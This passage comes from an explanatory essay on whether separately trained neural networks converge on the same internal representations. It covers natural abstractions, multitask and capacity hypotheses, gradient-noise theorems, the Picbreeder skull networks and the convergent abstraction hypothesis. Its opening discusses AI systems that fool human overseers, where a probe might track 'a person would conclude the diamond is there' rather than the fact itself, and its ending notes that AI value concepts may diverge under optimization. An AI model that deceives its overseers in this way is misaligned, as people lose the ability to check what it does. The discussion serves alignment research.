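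The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests an approach. Many different observations reveal whether the diamond is there, and its presence explains why they agree. If that makes it a natural latent, the translatability theorem guarantees that we can compute it from the hidden variables of any model that makes the same predictions and explains that agreement. People could then find the AI's counterpart of "the diamond is in the vault", read its value, and refer to it when they tell the AI what to protect. Wentworth calls a more ambitious version "alignment by default". In this version, an AI that predicts the human world well would form a concept of human values on its own, and people would then have to find that concept and make it the AI's goal.

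However, a good predictor of a world with people in it also needs a concept of what people will believe. Whenever people can check on the diamond, "the diamond is there" and "a person would conclude that the diamond is there" are either both true or both false. They differ only when someone has fooled the people, so a probe trained on human judgments could pick up either concept. Convergence doesn't help to determine which one it picked up, because both are human concepts and a capable AI would probably have both. Probes for truthfulness have the same ambiguity, since people decided which training answers were true.

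Skeptics also doubt that AI systems will keep sharing our concepts. Today's models may do so only because people produced their training data. That similarity is still useful, but it could disappear if developers trained AI differently. A system that learned only from simulations of protein folding, for example, might develop concepts with no human counterpart.

One reply is that a system trained on everything would have to learn the human concepts too. Skeptics answer that even the broadest data set contains only what people chose to measure, with instruments they designed. They add that physics may not have a single best set of concepts. For example, where light focuses into bright lines, as on the floor of a swimming pool, a theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness, and the actual pattern is easiest to understand by combining rays and waves. A system trained at every scale might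 therefore end up with a patchwork of concepts. But two such systems could still converge on the same patchwork if each scale has its own best concepts.

Another objection is that researchers readily notice features they recognize, such as the edge detectors that many vision networks share. Edge detectors are close to the mathematically best way to encode small image patches, so we would expect them in any good network. But some units respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and these combinations tend to differ between networks. Shared edge detectors are therefore weak evidence that networks will represent something as complicated as harm or consent in the same way.

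Systems that agreed on every concept and fact could still have different goals, just as two chess players can agree on who is winning but want opposite outcomes. A predictive distribution specifies how likely each outcome is, not which one a system will try to bring about. Proponents of natural abstractions can accept this, because they claim only that it is easier to point an AI at a concept it already has than to build that concept from scratch.

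But pointing requires influencing what the AI does, and the directions that best detect a concept may be poor at that. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models using either the best probe for truthfulness or the difference between the models' average activations for true and false answers. When the side effects on unrelated text were equal, the probe shifted the models toward true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in averages did.

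## Why would training pick one representation among many that predict equally well?

Separately trained networks have more in common than optimal prediction requires. If two networks output the same probabilities, their last layers are normally guaranteed to match only up to an invertible linear map, and their earlier layers are constrained even less. When networks nonetheless place the same inputs near each other, or when a rotation maps one network's vectors onto another's, something besides optimal prediction must have narrowed the choice. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: more tasks, larger models and a preference for simple solutions. Shared training data and the noise in gradient descent are other candidates.

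### More tasks

Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so there are fewer possible representations for a general-purpose model. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They treat each training example as a further constraint, and predicting the next word of varied text as a large collection of tasks.

Adding tasks can require a finer partition of the sequences. In the three-flip coin example, a predictor needs two groups of sequences to guess the fourth flip and four to give its probability. If it must also report the first flip, it needs six groups, and if it must report all three flips, it needs all eight. Two predictors that keep all eight sequences separate can't differ in what extra information they keep about the flips, because there is none left.

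Tasks can also fix a representation up to a linear map. Suppose a layer has three units, and the network computes its answer to each task as a weighted sum of them. One task constrains only one direction in the layer. Three independent tasks give three equations, which we can solve for the three units, so any two networks that solve all three tasks have linearly related layers. But adding more tasks doesn't fix the distances between inputs in the layer, because we can stretch the layer and adjust the weights to get the same answers.

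The variety of tasks matters more than their number. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that networks converge if their tasks together span the underlying structure of the data. Huh and colleagues accept that specialized systems might not converge, since a protein model and a self-driving car may have little in common. They also accept that limits on energy or computing power could favor shortcuts. The 2024 paper suggests that such limits could have the opposite effect, by removing superfluous activity from networks that have learned enough tasks.

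One observation by Huh and colleagues fits the hypothesis. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, matched language models better than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on a single image classification task. That further training also used no captions, so the narrower task may not be the cause. Vision models that do well on many tasks also resemble one another, but this may be because they are larger or were trained on more data.

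### Larger models

The capacity hypothesis assumes that a best representation exists. Under this hypothesis, small models can't learn it and instead learn different approximations, while large models all learn it.

More capacity removes differences caused by a lack of room, but it also lets predictors store superfluous information. In the coin example, the best two-group and three-group summaries of the flips keep different distinctions, but with room for four groups, every predictor can store the number of heads. With room for six, one predictor might also store the first flip and another the third, so they would differ again.

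Huh and colleagues ask what would stop a model with a billion parameters from learning its own overly complicated representation, and answer that models are biased toward simple solutions.

The evidence that larger models are more alike is also weaker than it first seemed. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the trend held for shared neighbors but shrank considerably for overall geometry. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that models and their capacity can fully explain alignment, because similarity scores also depend on the test inputs, for example on whether the words are common or rare.

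### Simple solutions

According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, deep networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Some of it may come from techniques such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Huh and colleagues argue that networks favor simple solutions even without these techniques.

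How much a bias toward simplicity would narrow the choice depends on what "simple" means. If it means storing as few bits as possible, the bias leads to the minimal sufficient statistic, which fixes which inputs are grouped together but not the distances between the groups. If it means small weights, the bias can fix the distances too, as in the linear networks of Braun, Grant and Saxe. Two networks with different biases could each find the simplest solution under their respective measures and still have different geometries.

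Experiments support the view that training favors compact representations, but not reliably. When Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five processes at once, the transformers favored a compact representation at first, even when it made their predictions worse. But in Sevetlidis's bird classifiers, ordinary training spread the last layer's variation over many directions that could not affect the answer.

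### Shared data or a shared world?

Networks trained on the same data learn the same chance patterns in that data as well as the real ones. This would make their predictions more alike and, through the readout, their last layers too. It would not remove unnecessary information or determine the distances.

Some overlap in subject matter seems necessary. Ziyin and Chuang, whose theorem comes next, cite a 2025 study by Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues that found no alignment between models trained on completely unrelated data. But the data need not be identical. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together a network trained on photos of objects and one trained on photos of places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

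Partial overlap may be enough if the representations are also minimal. Cifuentes notes that different networks usually learn from slightly different data, so it matters that the smallest linear models of similar processes stay close.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument in which networks need to share only the statistics of the world, not their data. Their learner sees two observations and must judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. It bases this judgment on the dot product of the two observations' vectors. For an optimal learner,

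f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If two events occur together twice as often as they would by chance, for example, the dot product is 0.69 + c.

This objective fixes the geometry of the representation. In an ordinary classifier, we can stretch the final vectors and shrink the label vectors without changing the predictions. Here the same function f produces both vectors, so stretching its output would change the predictions. Once we subtract the average vector, the dot products determine the representation up to a rotation or reflection. If photos and captions both correspond one-to-one with the same events, the same probabilities apply to both, so an image learner and a text learner should end up with the same geometry.

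To illustrate their argument, Huh and colleagues derived one map of colors from how often colors appear near each other in photos, and another from language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive colors. This is evidence that different data can lead to similar representations, although people took the photos and wrote the texts. The argument covers only learners of this type.

A cleaner test would train pairs of identical networks on samples from one source, varying only how many examples the two samples share. If the networks' representations are similar because of the shared examples, the similarity should fall as the overlap shrinks, whereas similarity that comes from the source's general statistics should appear in large samples even with no overlap.

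### How noise can choose a geometry

Gradient descent itself can also prefer one geometry. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem about this that first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics*, a paper they wrote with Yizhou Xu. It concerns deep linear networks, whose output is

M_O · W_D · … · W_1 · M_I · x

Training adjusts the weight matrices W_1 to W_D. The invertible matrices M_I and M_O stay fixed and represent the rest of the architecture, which can differ between networks. Two networks may also receive the inputs in different linear coordinates, such as centimeters for one and millimeters for the other. Both learn the same labels, which are a linear function of the inputs plus noise independent of the inputs.

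Such a network has infinitely many perfect solutions, because each layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear change in the layer before. Most of these solutions give the hidden layer a different geometry.

Stochastic gradient descent does not treat them all equally, because it takes steps of finite size and bases each step on a small sample of the data. To a first approximation, it behaves as if it were minimizing

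average loss + η · average squared gradient

where η is proportional to the step size and the gradient is the change in the weights that a single example calls for. For very small η, the second term only breaks ties. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, it favors those in which single examples disturb the weights least.

To see why this leaves so little choice, suppose we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by s and divide its outgoing weights by s. The gradient for the incoming weights shrinks by a factor of s, and the gradient for the outgoing weights grows by the same factor. If their average squares were a and b before the change, the total is now

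a/s² + b·s²

This has a single minimum, at s⁴ = a/b, where the two parts are equal. The same reasoning applies to a stretch in any other direction, so only rotations and reflections remain free. Because the noise in the labels is independent of the inputs, only the overall scale of the balanced solution depends on the fixed matrices or the input coordinates.

The theorem therefore implies that every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. The networks may differ in depth and width, as long as every layer is wide enough to carry the information the output needs. The CKA between any two of these layers is 1, the maximum.

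For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer has to output two independent lengths, x₁ and x₂. Both vary by the same amount in centimeters, and their labels contain equal amounts of independent noise. Network A receives both lengths in centimeters, while Network B receives x₁ in millimeters, so that number is ten times as large. The table shows the resulting hidden layers, up to a rotation or reflection.

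| What breaks the tie | Network A | Network B | CKA between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gradients | (x₁, x₂) | (2.67x₁, 2.67x₂) | 1 |
| Smallest weights | (x₁, x₂) | (3.16x₁, x₂) | 0.77 |

All four networks make the same predictions. If training favors small gradients, B's hidden layer is an enlarged copy of A's. If it favors small weights, B's hidden layer still partly reflects the input data's units. Weight decay, one of the sources of simplicity that Huh and colleagues list, can therefore prevent networks from converging.

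Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three causes Huh and colleagues proposed explains the convergence in their model. All the solutions compute the same function, so they do not differ in capacity or in the tasks they solve. Whether they differ in simplicity depends partly on how simplicity is defined, since a preference for small gradients is arguably a simplicity bias.

Apart from weight decay, Ziyin and Chuang list five other ways to break the match:

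- If training takes infinitely small steps and has no noise, the result depends on the starting weights.
- If a network gets stuck before it reaches the best solution, it may represent only part of what it needs.
- If the two networks' labels are in different coordinates, their hidden layers can differ, although different input coordinates do no harm.
- If each network's inputs contain features that the other's lack, and the labels depend on them, the networks learn different things.
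- If the favored solution is too sensitive to small changes in the weights, training with finite steps can't settle there.

The theorem describes the best solutions under the approximate objective. It does not prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches them.

### Beyond linear networks

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) tested the prediction on pairs of six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. Every layer of one network became almost perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, both in linear networks and in networks with the nonlinear tanh function. In two vision transformers of different sizes, the layers were clearly but far from perfectly aligned, and later layers matched better than the first ones.

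The result is likely to be weaker in large models. In the linear solution, the middle layers all match because they only rotate what they receive, whereas the layers in a language model compute different things. The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the input, but the next word is much more predictable in some contexts than in others. Finally, many networks train with weight decay, which works against the balance of gradients.

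Part of this mechanism extends to nonlinear networks. Ziyin and colleagues show that gradients also tend to balance in networks with ReLU units and between the query and key matrices of attention. Training can therefore favor some weights over others that compute the same function. But balanced gradients in two nonlinear networks do not by themselves imply that the networks' representations match.

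### The same picture, drawn differently

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but were found in different ways. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so the whole representation is visible.

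One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, with no fixed target, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues converted the network into a standard layered form, gave a copy random starting weights, and trained the copy with gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

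The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers are an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture.

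Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several separate mechanisms, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation.

A rotation might reveal the same order in both networks. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

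This is strong evidence that equal outputs, shared data and equal size are not enough to produce the same internal organization. It is weaker evidence against convergence among ordinary networks, because it compares two very different search processes. Two networks trained with gradient descent could still develop similar patchworks. Each network also had to draw only one picture, so there was little pressure from multiple tasks. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would force a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it.

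Kumar and colleagues also don't blame gradient descent alone. When researchers in an earlier experiment gave the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder particular pictures as targets, it produced larger and more convoluted networks than the originals. Kumar's team suspects the order of discovery matters more. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on the symmetry.

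Their evidence from language models is more tentative. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. But as the skull shows, we can't tell from correct answers whether a network uses one mechanism or several.

### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

Later work suggests that trained networks can develop orderly, reusable parts under the right conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) uses the Picbreeder skull, butterfly and apple as references and varies the depth of trained networks and the number of connections. Such parts emerge only within a narrow range of both. Architecture is therefore a separate influence on which representation a network learns, since two networks with equal outputs could differ in whether they fall within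 that range.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units than one trained without the reward. The method also helped transformers learn division modulo 97. With weight decay, the typical transformer needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it had not seen.

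Both results support a simplicity bias as a possible cause of convergence, but they also imply that the bias in ordinary training isn't always strong enough. Sheppard and colleagues had to add the pressure toward regularity themselves.

Even orderly representations need not be unique. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of the function |x|, observed only between −1 and 1. One network might represent it as a V whose arms rise forever, and another as a repeating zigzag. Both fit the data perfectly, and both represent the symmetry only once. Changing one weight might alter the slope in the first network and the frequency in the second. Only data from outside the interval would decide between them.

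Internal differences can matter once training continues. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on only the right half of the V, first toward a new slope and then back to the old one. Networks built by hand to represent the symmetry preserved the left half much better than ordinary trained networks. This advantage could disappear if the new slope differed too much from the old one.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations in causal terms. Two networks can make the same predictions on all observed data but different predictions about what would happen after an intervention. If we require their predictions about interventions to match too, fewer representations count as equivalent. Some of the freedom in which representation a network learns may therefore come from the limits of the data rather than from arbitrary choices in training.

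### Convergence as in evolution

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different. All needed to swim fast, and water resists some shapes more than others. But the similarity also depends on a backbone, which all three inherited. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, look quite different.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, from May 2026, applies this idea to concepts. Under this hypothesis, learning systems develop the same concepts if they face similar data and pressures, and if only a few solutions work well. Nearly all of them face pressure to compress information. An apple contains an enormous number of atoms, but a few numbers for its position and motion are often enough to predict how it will move. Proponents therefore expect even aliens to have concepts of objects and numbers. Other concepts may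 depend on a system's senses, size, architecture or training.

This claim is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which attributes convergence mainly to the structure of the world. It also differs from the idea that all good predictors approach a unique optimum. The table compares the two views' predictions.

| Comparison | If there is a unique optimum | If convergence depends on shared pressures |
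|---|---|---|
| Different architectures learn the same data | Differences fade as predictions improve | Differences can remain among good predictors |
| Different search methods find the same function | The representations match | The representations can differ |
| Someone searches for inputs that expose differences | Agreement survives among near-optimal systems | Agreement can break down |

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Riechers and colleagues found the same belief states in four architectures, as we would expect if there were a unique optimum, but the states matched only up to a linear map. In the maze experiment of Li, Ma and colleagues, similarity seemed to depend more on architecture than on success. The skull networks support the second view on search methods.

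Proponents' last comparison uses image classifiers. A classifier and a person usually agree on what is an apple, but a change that people barely notice can make the classifier label an apple a toaster. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white parts as snow. The human-like concept therefore seems to depend on the training setup. Defenders of a unique optimum can reply that the original classifiers were not good enough, since they misclassified the altered images.

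An AI's concept of goodness might likewise match the human concept in ordinary situations but differ from it when a powerful system optimizes for the AI's version. Proponents of the convergent abstraction hypothesis see this as a reason to be cautious about handing important decisions to AI systems that seem to share human values.

One objection is that the hypothesis is hard to separate from its rival. Shared pressures and the structure of the world can be two descriptions of the same cause, as with wings, which evolved several times because the physics of flight allows few alternatives. The hypothesis is also hard to refute if its proponents can explain every failure to converge by pointing to some difference in conditions. To test it, they would have to say in advance which conditions matter and then vary them one at a time, as Ziyin and colleagues did when they compared training with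 and without weight decay.
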